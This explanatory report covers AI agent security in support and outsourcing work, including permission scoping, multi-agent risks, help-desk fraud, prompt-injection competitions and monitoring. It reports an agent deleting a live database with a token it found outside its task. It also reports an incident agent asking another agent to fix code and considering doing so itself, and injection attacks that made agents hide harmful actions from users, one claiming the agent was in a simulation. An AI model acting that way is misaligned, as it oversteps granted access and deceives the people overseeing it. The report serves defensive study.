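
PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

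Jer Crane, the founder, had the agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. In the account quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task, and the deletion took nine seconds. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), from the security vendor Secure.com, reports that the token had been created to add and remove web domains but permitted any operation.

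Rental businesses lost access to their records. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone and said that the backups were gone too. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that by the following Monday he could confirm the data was back. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disaster.

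Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That is a fair description of what happened, but a poor defence, because an agent that can read a file can use any credential in it. A review of the agent's access therefore has to include every token it can reach, as well as the permissions it was meant to have.

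Railway accepts part of the blame. It offered tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, but Abdelwahab writes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest route produced the broadest one. A token confined to the staging environment would have saved the live database. But these levels mainly limit where a token works and do much less to limit what it can do there. The token was meant for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a narrower token for that project might still have allowed the deletion.

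Railway's first remedy works even if someone chooses the wrong token. Its website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but volumes deleted by programs that sent commands directly were not held. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, offers a fixed set of tools and gives access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so he goes too far when he says these limits mean it cannot go rogue.

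The PocketOS deletion is unusual mainly because both sides published so much about it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count doesn't measure how often agents fail, but it makes the deletion look less like a freak accident.

### An experiment with permissions for each task

Noyan's experiment tested whether software can give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. It used 600 requests like those employees send to an assistant. The requests came from his earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which also set out the design he wanted to test. A language model wrote them for a fictional software company with six departments. It did not see the list of permissions, so it could not tailor its wording to them. In a separate step, a model labelled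 each request with the fewest permissions that would complete it.

An expert reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. The reviewer and the model disagreed on 20. After a second look, the reviewer attributed ten disagreements to human error and eight to model error, and could not settle the other two. One person did all the checking, and the requests are synthetic, but the result suggests that people also find it hard to say exactly what access a task needs.

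There are 15 permissions, including reading the company database, reading e-mail, sending e-mail to outsiders and making web requests. Noyan weights each by risk: four have a weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1. An agent with all 15 therefore has an exposure of 12 + 16 + 3 = 31 points.

Issuing refunds can serve as an example, although Noyan's list has no permission for it. Suppose the task needs one permission of weight 3 and two of weight 2. The agent keeps 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 31 points, so limiting it to the task removes 24/31, or 77%, of the exposure.

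The design decides which permissions to grant in three layers, and an agent receives a permission only if all three allow it:

- A role limit lists everything the employee's department may ever use.
- A task classifier reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs. Noyan used RoBERTa-large, a small language model that can run on a company's own computers, and trained it on 500 of the requests. It demands more confidence before granting a riskier permission.
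- A set of banned combinations removes one permission from a dangerous pair. For example, an agent that can read the database usually may not make web requests, because together they would let it send the data out. The bans build on Willison's warning about such combinations.

Noyan measured the results on the remaining 100 requests.

| Layers in use | Average points left, of 31 | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
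|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limit | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits, the method outsourcing relies on, left most of the exposure in place. The comparison with an agent that holds all 15 permissions overstates every layer's benefit, since a company with any access policy would already have role limits. The classifier removed 78% of the exposure that remained under role limits, which is still a large improvement. The support department, which Noyan calls Customer Success, had a role limit of 21 points, and the refund agent's 7 points would be a third of that.

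### Permissions wrongly removed

The exposure figure counts every permission a layer removes, including those the task needed, so a classifier that refused everything would score 100%. In the refund example, a classifier that wrongly removed one of the weight-2 permissions would leave the agent with 5 points. The exposure removed would rise from 77% to 84%, but the customer would not get the refund.

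This distortion affects the results in the table. Adding the role limit to the classifier improved the figure by 0.2 percentage points, and Noyan traces the whole gain to two requests that lost a permission they needed.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be necessary, averaged across permission types. At the classifier's recommended setting, 91.5% of the permissions granted were necessary by that average, but 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that Noyan tried in place of the classifier, wrongly restricted about half as many tasks at the standard setting but granted more unnecessary permissions.

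For the provider with 20,000 tickets a day, an error rate of 21% would mean about 4,200 tickets a day on which the agent had to stop and ask for more access, or fail. A deployer could send these to people, who would then need the access themselves. Another way to limit the damage is to apply strict rules only to the riskiest decisions. When Noyan replaced the classifier's judgement on external e-mail with a fixed list of approved cases, the share of wrongly restricted tasks fell from 21% to 18%, and the permissions granted became more accurate.

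Noyan also found that many of the remaining errors came from permissions that were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the cases in which the classifier granted too much. The same permission covers looking up a delivery date and copying every customer's address, so no classifier can allow one without the other. He suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. Limiting a support agent to the record of the customer who wrote in would restrict access further.

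Some tasks need more access than their description suggests. An agent investigating a fault may at first need only the ticket, then the program's code, and then permission to run it. The classifier works from the original request, so it cannot predict these later needs. Just-in-time access would let the agent request more access as it works, but a person or system would have to judge each request, and an agent under an attacker's influence would also request more access.

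### When an attacker writes the task

The classifier grants permissions based on an ordinary-language description of the task, so anyone who can influence the description can influence the permissions. Noyan acknowledges that it will grant excess access if the description is poisoned. His design limits that access to what the role allows, minus the banned combinations. None of the 600 requests in the experiment had a poisoned description, so the results do not show how often such an attack would succeed.

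The danger is greater in customer support than at Noyan's fictional company, where an employee writes the request. A support agent gets its task from a customer, who may be a stranger with good reason to claim that the task needs the whole database. A deployer could avoid this by ignoring the customer's wording when it sets permissions. If it splits the work between two sessions, with a form passed between them, it can give each request type on the form a fixed set of permissions. An attacker could still get a delivery query classed as a refund, but could not create a new set of permissions.

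The banned combinations are supposed to hold when the classifier fails. To test them, Noyan removed the classifier and applied the bans to each department's full role limit. The bans cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They had no effect on the support department, whose role contained no banned pair. Almost all of the blocked tasks used only one permission of a banned pair, but failed because the role included both and the rule removed one in advance. Noyan concludes that software should enforce the bans while the agent works, and intervene only when an agent that has used one permission of a pair tries to use the other. He has not yet tested that version.

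### Harmless permissions that combine

A company can apply least privilege to every agent and still be in danger. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do together. An agent with no access to confidential files may be able to approve another agent's access to them. An agent may also write to a folder that another reads and acts on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, raises the same concern that groups of agents can acquire abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved.

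For example, a support desk might have one agent that can update customers' contact details and another that can send a password reset link to the email address on file. An attacker could take over a customer's account by asking the first agent to change the address and then asking the second for a reset. Both permissions are ordinary, and each agent would have stayed within its own. Replying only to the address on the account would not prevent this, because the attacker would already control that address.

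Parisel's remedy is to map the possible chains before deployment. The deployer arranges its systems in a tree, with the company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F / 2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to the Operations division, one level below the top, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a finance resource and an engineering resource is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two resources in different parts of Finance are only 0.05 apart.

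The deployer then looks for pairs of agents that can affect each other, either because one writes something the other reads or because they can exchange messages. It links a pair if their actions span more than a chosen distance. It can then follow the links to list everything an agent might cause through others. A set of agents passes if no agent's reach is too wide, the deployer has explicitly approved every link, and no chain of links combines powers that should stay separate.

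One pair of agents in Parisel's example fails this last test, although each agent is within its own limit. The first agent submits evidence to a queue. The second reads the evidence and decides whether to release something that the first can then use. The first agent can therefore influence the decision on its own request, even though it cannot approve the request itself.

Parisel tests the method only on this invented company. The method depends on an accurate map of every system and permission, and it treats any possible influence as certain, which could produce many false alarms. It could also miss the password reset. Both support agents work on the same customer record, so the distance there is zero, and if the rest of their work is in the same department, their link may never reach the threshold. Parisel acknowledges a related weakness, that the measure does not distinguish reading a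 resource from deleting it. A deployer would do well to check every case in which one agent writes what another relies on, however close together they are.

Once the deployer has found a dangerous chain, it can break the chain at either end. It could require the customer to confirm a change of address from the old address, or have a second party approve the change. It could also refuse to send a reset link for several days after the address changes, much as Noyan would ban a pair of permissions during the work. The deployer has to tie that rule to the customer's record, because checking each agent separately would show only a permitted address change and a permitted password reset.

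## Deceiving the worker: help-desk fraud and prompt injection

A help desk has to verify who is asking before it resets a password. An impostor who passes that check can do whatever the account holder can do, so least privilege offers little protection. Clorox says the check failed in 2023 at a help desk that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for it. At Meta, it failed in 2026 while an AI agent was handling the requests.

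### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Clorox, an American maker of household products, hired Cognizant in 2013 to run its employee service desk, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* describes the procedure Clorox says it gave the desk. Workers had to send anyone who wanted a new password to MyID, Clorox's tool for verifying employees and letting them reset passwords themselves. If MyID was unavailable, the worker had to check the name of the caller's manager and the caller's MyID user name before resetting the password, then e-mail both the employee and the manager.

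In August 2023, criminals phoned the desk several times and asked for passwords. Clorox alleges that the workers handed them over without asking any of the required questions. In one recorded call, the criminal says he can't connect because he has no password, and the worker offers to provide one. Clorox also alleges in its complaint that workers reset multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, and changed the phone numbers that received login codes.

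The criminals used these credentials to enter Clorox's network, and their attack left the company unable to ship many orders. Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, about $50 million of that was for repairing the damage and the rest was for the failure to get products to retailers.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a "narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's security system "inept". Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts, but that the desk was negligent if the callers only had to ask.

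In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court treated the handling of passwords and MFA as a critical security function rather than low-level administration, and held that failures like those alleged could support a claim of gross negligence. This weakens the "narrow scope" defence, since a narrow job can still be sensitive. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for a case, so nobody has yet established what happened on the calls.

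Cognizant's criticism of Clorox may also have some merit. If the complaint is accurate, a worker could reset a password and MFA without entering any evidence that they had verified the caller's identity, so the procedure worked only if every worker followed it on every call. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that workers were following the procedure.

### One provider, many clients

Criminals have good reason to call a firm that runs help desks for 20 companies. Its workers have access to all 20, and an attacker who learns how they handle requests can use that knowledge against each client.

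SC Media reported that on April 7, 2026, Google analyst Austin Larsen warned of a group that uses this approach. The group, which Google calls UNC6783, had targeted several dozen large companies to steal data and demand a ransom. Larsen said it "primarily focuses on compromising" the BPO firms that work for those companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Warns of New Campaign Targeting BPOs to Steal Corporate Data*, though it sometimes approaches the companies' own support staff. The attackers contact workers through live chat and direct them to fake login pages. They can get past ordinary MFA and then register their own devices on the worker's account so they can return later.

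SecurityWeek connects the group with a hacker known as Mr. Raccoon, who claimed to have stolen data from Adobe through a provider in India. By his account, he tricked a support worker into installing malicious software, then wrote to a manager from the worker's e-mail address and obtained a login to the support system. He said he exported millions of support tickets with a single request. Adobe had not responded when SecurityWeek published its report. If the claim is true, deceiving two people was enough to obtain the records of a very large number of customers, because the login allowed everything to be exported at once.

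Model developers are in a similar position to these providers. Because many agents run on the same few models, an attacker who finds a message that misleads one model can try it on many otherwise unrelated companies.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta released an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and, in the company's words, "resolve account issues from start to finish". According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta designed it to take over routine account recovery from human support workers. Attackers asked the assistant to connect their own e-mail addresses to other people's Instagram accounts. The system then e-mailed them the means to reset the passwords, which let them lock out the owners.

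The takeovers began around April 17, according to a notice Meta filed in Maine (described in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). They attracted little public attention until May 31, when instructions for taking over accounts spread on the messaging service Telegram. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that attackers had posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta later disputed that the White House account was taken over this way. Other attackers took short user names, which collectors buy for large sums.

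Meta says it discovered the problem on May 31. On Monday, June 1, its spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had fixed it. More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and people in the Telegram channels said the method still worked. Some of those users may have only then noticed an earlier theft.

The official count is 20,225 people. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents with a broader figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers got into 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The official figure may be somewhat too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count of 37 people affected in that state an upper bound, because the real owners might have made some of the resets and logins.

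The letter attributes the failure to "a bug in a separate code path". The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account, but it did not compare the two properly. Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended. On this account, the assistant passed on an improper request and the software that should have rejected the request carried it out, so the attackers did not need to trick the model.

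Meta's explanation is convincing but incomplete, and it affects which fix to choose. A more suspicious model might have turned some attackers away, but a working comparison of the two addresses would have stopped every attacker who supplied their own address. Meta still let an agent start resets without making sure that the comparison worked.

The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the person's identity. The Clorox recordings make that hard to assume.

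MFA protected many of the account holders, because a thief with a new password still could not log in without a second proof of identity. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with MFA. KrebsOnSecurity thought that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of MFA Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. But MFA adds little protection if the worker who resets the password can also reset MFA, as the help desk at Clorox allegedly did for the callers.

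Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected accounts go through a security check. It promised to fix the address check before restoring the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan suggest a narrower response. They record a decision to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave all other products running.

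### Instructions and data in the same text

The attackers at Meta made their request openly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in an e-mail, a web page or a file that the agent opens for someone else. The attack is harder to notice because the user may see only a normal answer.

The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. The surrounding software joins the deployer's instructions, the customer's message and the results of each tool into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses the whole sequence to produce its next step. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the deployer's instructions more weight than text from a tool. This training makes the model more likely to ignore an instruction in a customer's e-mail, but no separate mechanism prevents the instruction from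 affecting the result.

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Careless websites inserted whatever a visitor typed directly into a database command, so a visitor could type a command in the surname box and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats the surname as data, whatever it contains. A support agent cannot separate commands and data in this way, because it has to understand a customer's e-mail to learn what the customer wants. The same part of the system that understands "please send my refund to the card I used" might also act on "ignore the refund limit".

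A human worker also has to interpret what strangers say, but she knows that a letter came from a customer even if it is signed with her manager's name, and she can ask her manager about it in person. The model has only the text to judge from, and it can identify who wrote each part correctly nearly always but still be wrong when somebody has designed the text to mislead it.

### A competition to mislead agents

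The security company Gray Swan measured this weakness in a public competition run with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The competitor could write one piece of what the agent would read, such as a marketing e-mail, and had to make the agent do something harmful. In the inbox scenario, the competitor had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The competitor also had to make the agent hide what it had done, because a user who learns of an attack may be able to undo it.

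In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A conventional program determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer on whether it concealed the attack. The organisers hid the models' names from competitors and removed duplicate attacks.

Competitors made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used ordinary software tools, as a support agent does, compared with 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

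These percentages depend heavily on the test design. Competitors could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger writing to a support address would have to guess. On the other hand, the figures are lower because an attack counted only if the agent's answer concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those were excluded because its answer revealed the attack. Such attacks still do harm, since an agent that e-mails out a customer's records has leaked them even if it then admits it.

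A low rate per attempt also gives limited comfort when attempts are cheap. If each one has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some messages fail however often an attacker sends them. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after about 25 independent attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A deployer therefore learns little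 from a single success rate unless the test resembles its own system.

Newer results are mixed. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it covers. But in *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, a language model judged that 19.6% of attack runs had compromised the agent. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The tests use different attacks and tasks, so the higher average in *INFUSE* does not show that agents have become less resistant since the competition. None of the tests suggests that a deployer can assume its agent will always resist.

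### Using the same message again

Bribing or deceiving people takes effort each time. The criminals who bought customer data from TaskUs workers had to find people willing to sell it. The attackers who breached Clorox had to phone the help desk and talk to whoever answered. Any of those workers might have refused, asked a colleague or reported the attempt, and a report could have alerted their coworkers.

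Every copy of an agent has the same model and usually the same instructions, so an attacker who finds a message that works on one copy can send it to all of them with almost no extra effort. Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, notes that an AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times without becoming suspicious or asking a supervisor for help. Meta's count averages about 460 hijacked accounts a day over the 44 days before the company discovered the attacks, although the daily number probably varied.

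Messages that beat one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Only 44 had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. One competitor told the agent, in 63 nearly identical messages, that it was inside a simulation with its own controls. These messages succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

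Attacks often failed when the researchers reused them, even on the model they had originally beaten. This is a small obstacle for an attacker, who can send a second copy as easily as the first.

Having identical agents can also help the defender. Meta could disable its assistant everywhere on the day it found the problem, whereas Cognizant would have had to retrain every help-desk worker, and some might still have forgotten. But this helps only once the defender notices the attack, which took Meta more than six weeks.

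### Verification that the worker cannot waive

A better-trained worker or a more resistant model will make fewer mistakes, but the check still depends on the judgement of the party the attacker is trying to deceive. The alternative is to put the check in the software that changes the account, so that the change cannot happen without it. Like the written procedure at Clorox, an instruction telling an agent to "always verify the customer's identity" does not achieve this.

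For a password reset, a deployer could build the check as follows:

1. The worker or agent names an account and asks to start a recovery. The request has no field for a new e-mail address.
2. The software sends a one-time code to an address or device that was already on the account.
3. The customer enters the code on a separate page, so the worker or agent never handles it.
4. The software permits a reset of that account for a few minutes. It rejects every other request, whatever the worker or agent says about it.

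A caller could then convince the worker that he had lost his phone and still not get a reset. A prompt injection would not help either, because the agent cannot skip a step. The software also has to tie the permission to one account. Otherwise an attacker could prove ownership of his own account and then ask the agent to reset someone else's.

Clorox had a tool that verified employees, but its procedure let the help-desk worker ask questions instead when the tool was unavailable. Those questions were a fairly weak check even when the worker asked them, since an outsider can often find out who somebody's manager is. An attacker will choose the easiest way in, so the exceptions need a check as strong as the normal one.

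The check also has to work. Meta intended its software to reject an unfamiliar address, but the software accepted it. Engineers could run an automated test after every code change that requests a reset with an address not on the account and raises an alarm if the request succeeds. This is much easier than testing an agent against every message an attacker might write, because the test has only two possible outcomes and the correct one is known in advance.

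Changes to MFA deserve at least the same protection as changes to a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns of New Threat Group Targeting BPOs and Helpdesks*, UNC6783 uses stolen logins to register its own devices, and Larsen recommends regular audits of newly registered devices and hardware security keys for support staff. A key works only on the website where its owner registered it, so a worker fooled by a fake login page still cannot give the attacker a usable response from the key.

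Enforced verification works best where software can compare a request with a stored fact. Software can confirm that a person controls an e-mail address, but not that an agent was right to leave a contract deadline out of a summary. For harmful actions that can't be checked against such a fact, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what the agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding which actions it takes. One such design is the form with no free text that passes a request from one session to another.

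### Genuine users who fail the check

A strict check excludes some of the people account recovery is supposed to help. Someone who has lost both their phone and access to their old email address cannot receive a code. If an account has been stolen, the thief may have already replaced the phone number and email address on file, and software that relies only on those details will send the code to the thief and treat the owner as an impostor.

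Meta built its assistant partly because recovery was already difficult. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a security blog that says regaining a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta told Isaac and Tan that 30% more users in the United States and Canada recovered hacked accounts in 2025 because of AI agents. That gain came before the March 2026 release of the assistant that attackers exploited, so it does not measure that assistant's benefit, but it suggests that many genuine owners had been unable to recover their accounts.

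A company can offer these people a slower route. It might accept other evidence of ownership, send a warning to every address and device on the account, and wait several days before making the change. An owner who receives the warning can stop an impostor. The delay is hard on a shop that sells through Instagram and has just lost its account. During the wait, a thief who already controls the account can keep writing to the shop's customers.

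Employers can verify identity more easily than large platforms because they know their staff. A Clorox employee who cannot use MyID could show an identity card at an office, or ask a manager to confirm the request from the manager's own account. This might take the employee a morning, and the help desk would need people to handle such cases. A platform with hundreds of millions of users cannot ask each of them to visit an office, so it has to choose between turning away more genuine account owners and accepting evidence that an impostor could forge.

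## Session recording and the time it takes to stop an agent

Identity checks and permissions don't stop a dishonest worker who opens only the accounts her job allows, so outsourcing firms also record what workers do. A recording can deter theft, alert someone in time to stop it, or help an investigator work out what happened. Outsourcing firms have relied mainly on deterrence and later investigation because a person usually steals slowly enough for a late response to limit the loss, but an AI agent can take as much in an afternoon as a person takes in months.

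### What outsourcing firms record

Call-centre software can record almost everything a worker does. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, reviewed several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a leading vendor. Genesys products can record and transcribe every call and capture the worker's screen. Add-on programs count keystrokes and mouse clicks. One takes a webcam picture of a home worker every 60 seconds and checks it for phones, pens and paper. Christl worked from vendors' manuals and marketing, which leave it unclear how many employers use each function.

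That kind of camera might have caught the workers at TaskUs who allegedly photographed their screens. If a phone is in view for three seconds per photograph, a webcam that takes one picture a minute has a 5% chance of catching any particular photograph. But a worker who takes 200 photographs a day has the phone out for ten minutes, so if the webcam were pointing at her hands, about ten of its pictures would show the phone. The software would still have to recognise it.

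Clients often record administrators more closely than staff who take customer calls, because a single command on a server can do more harm than a hundred calls. The credential vault that opens a contractor's connection can also save the session as a video, with an index of typed commands. An investigator can search for the command that deleted a file and watch the minutes before it.

Supervisors don't have time to watch every recording, so they pick a few calls per worker and score them. If a worker handles 800 tickets a month and misuses 1% of them, a random sample of five tickets has about a 5% chance of including a misused one. Software can help choose which calls to review. Genesys, for example, can find calls in which somebody said "cancel my account" or "calm down", and it can rate how positive each side sounded. This works better for finding rude workers than thieves, because a worker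 who looks up an account between calls leaves no conversation to rate.

Alerts on unusual lookups are meant to catch workers who steal customer data. Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, built a monitoring system called Observer on Genesys software. According to a Genesys brochure that Christl cites, Observer raises an alert when a worker regularly keeps customers on hold too long and has also passed a threshold for customer data lookups. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, because a busy worker may have good reasons to look up many customers. But a thief who didn't regularly keep customers on hold too long would escape the alert. A more direct test is whether each lookup had a reason, such as an open ticket from that customer.

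### How monitoring changes what people do

Some of the best evidence that monitoring reduces theft comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five American chains. Some waiters stole by pocketing a customer's cash and cancelling the sale in the computer. The chains adopted a program that looked for blatant cases and named the waiters in a weekly report to managers. The vendor's team installed it restaurant by restaurant, following its own travel schedule rather than starting where theft was worst. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that had the program with those still waiting for it.

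The theft the program could detect fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, far more than the known theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters worked harder at selling to replace the lost income, or that the program also stopped theft it could not detect. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behavior. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but they seldom left soon after a report named them, so managers do not seem to have fired many.

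Waiters may have switched to tricks the program missed, but revenue rose, so this probably doesn't explain most of the drop in theft. Theft fell even though managers received their reports up to a week late. A waiter who expects to be at work next week still has reason to worry about next week's report. Pierce and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment in call centres, where a higher risk of audit led some workers to invent fewer donations.

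*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested a quicker response in a hospital trial. Over seven months in 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital e-mailed 219 of them that night to say that it had identified them and that opening the record was a privacy violation. Four of those employees (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who received no e-mail. Those 90 committed a total of 326 further violations.

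The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but says the hospital chose the recipients at random. One of its authors worked at Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. The larger problem for outsourcing is that the trial mostly covered a different kind of offence. Of the 326 further violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, which looks like curiosity about somebody the employee knew. A worker who sells records wants a different customer's record each time and already knows the sale is wrong, so a polite e-mail would probably have less effect on him.

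### What monitoring costs workers

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10), slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (r = 0.09), which includes slacking and wasting the employer's resources. They found no relationship between monitoring and performance (r = −0.01). Correlations (r) run from −1 to 1, and a correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation.

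This seems to conflict with the restaurant study. One likely reason is that the restaurant program looked for a specific offence, whereas much monitoring measures how hard people work. The correlation also doesn't show whether monitoring provokes bad behaviour or employers monitor more where behaviour is already bad. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects of monitoring on workers. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) associates lower stress and burnout with managers who use monitoring to develop workers rather than discipline them.

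Workers also learn to get round the measurements. Christl recounts Josh Dzieza's reporting from an insurance call centre where software scored workers' empathy. It flagged one worker who was laughing with joy over the birth of a child, and a supervisor had to review the call. Another worker said that people could meet the target by saying "sorry" a lot. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on interviews and Reddit posts, describes workers in several industries who use technical tricks to resist surveillance. If a client uses the same recordings to catch thieves and to speed up honest workers, the honest workers have a reason to avoid being recorded.

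### A fuller record of an agent's work

A deployer can record an agent more completely than a provider can record a person, because the software that carries out the agent's requests can log every one. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes how the company's workplace agent, Claude Cowork, can send every tool call to the customer's own security monitoring system. Each entry records the tool, the details of the request, whether it succeeded, how long it took and which user the agent was working for. Clinton notes that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet cover Cowork in July 2026, so customers had to set up this stream themselves. The stream includes what users typed by default, so the log is another store of private data to protect.

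A program can check all of these log entries, whereas a supervisor could sample only five calls. If the agent has its own identity in the log, the program can list every account the agent opened last month without a matching ticket.

Investigators can sometimes also rerun the agent, which they can't do with a person. This requires that the deployer logged everything the model received, including the tools' replies, and that the developer still offers the same version of the model. Investigators can then go back to the moment before a bad refund, run the model from there 50 times and count how often it issues the refund again. Next, they can remove one paragraph of the customer's e-mail and repeat the test. If the refunds stop, that paragraph probably mattered.

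Clinton describes a case in which the record was useful, involving an Anthropic agent that helped with technical incidents. The agent could read system logs, open a discussion channel and draft a report. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before anyone arrived. It could not change the code, so it messaged another agent that could and asked for a fix. Staff later read in its written reasoning that it had considered its assigned work finished, noticed that no human was there and wondered about fixing the problem itself.

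The log recorded the agent's reasoning, which made an unexpected action easy to understand, but staff read it only afterward. A separate rule requiring a person to review code before it goes live kept the agent from changing the live system unchecked.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Citrix wants agents' logs to include "every decision, every output", but software can record only outputs. The closest thing to a record of a decision is the reasoning that many models write before they act, which is also output.

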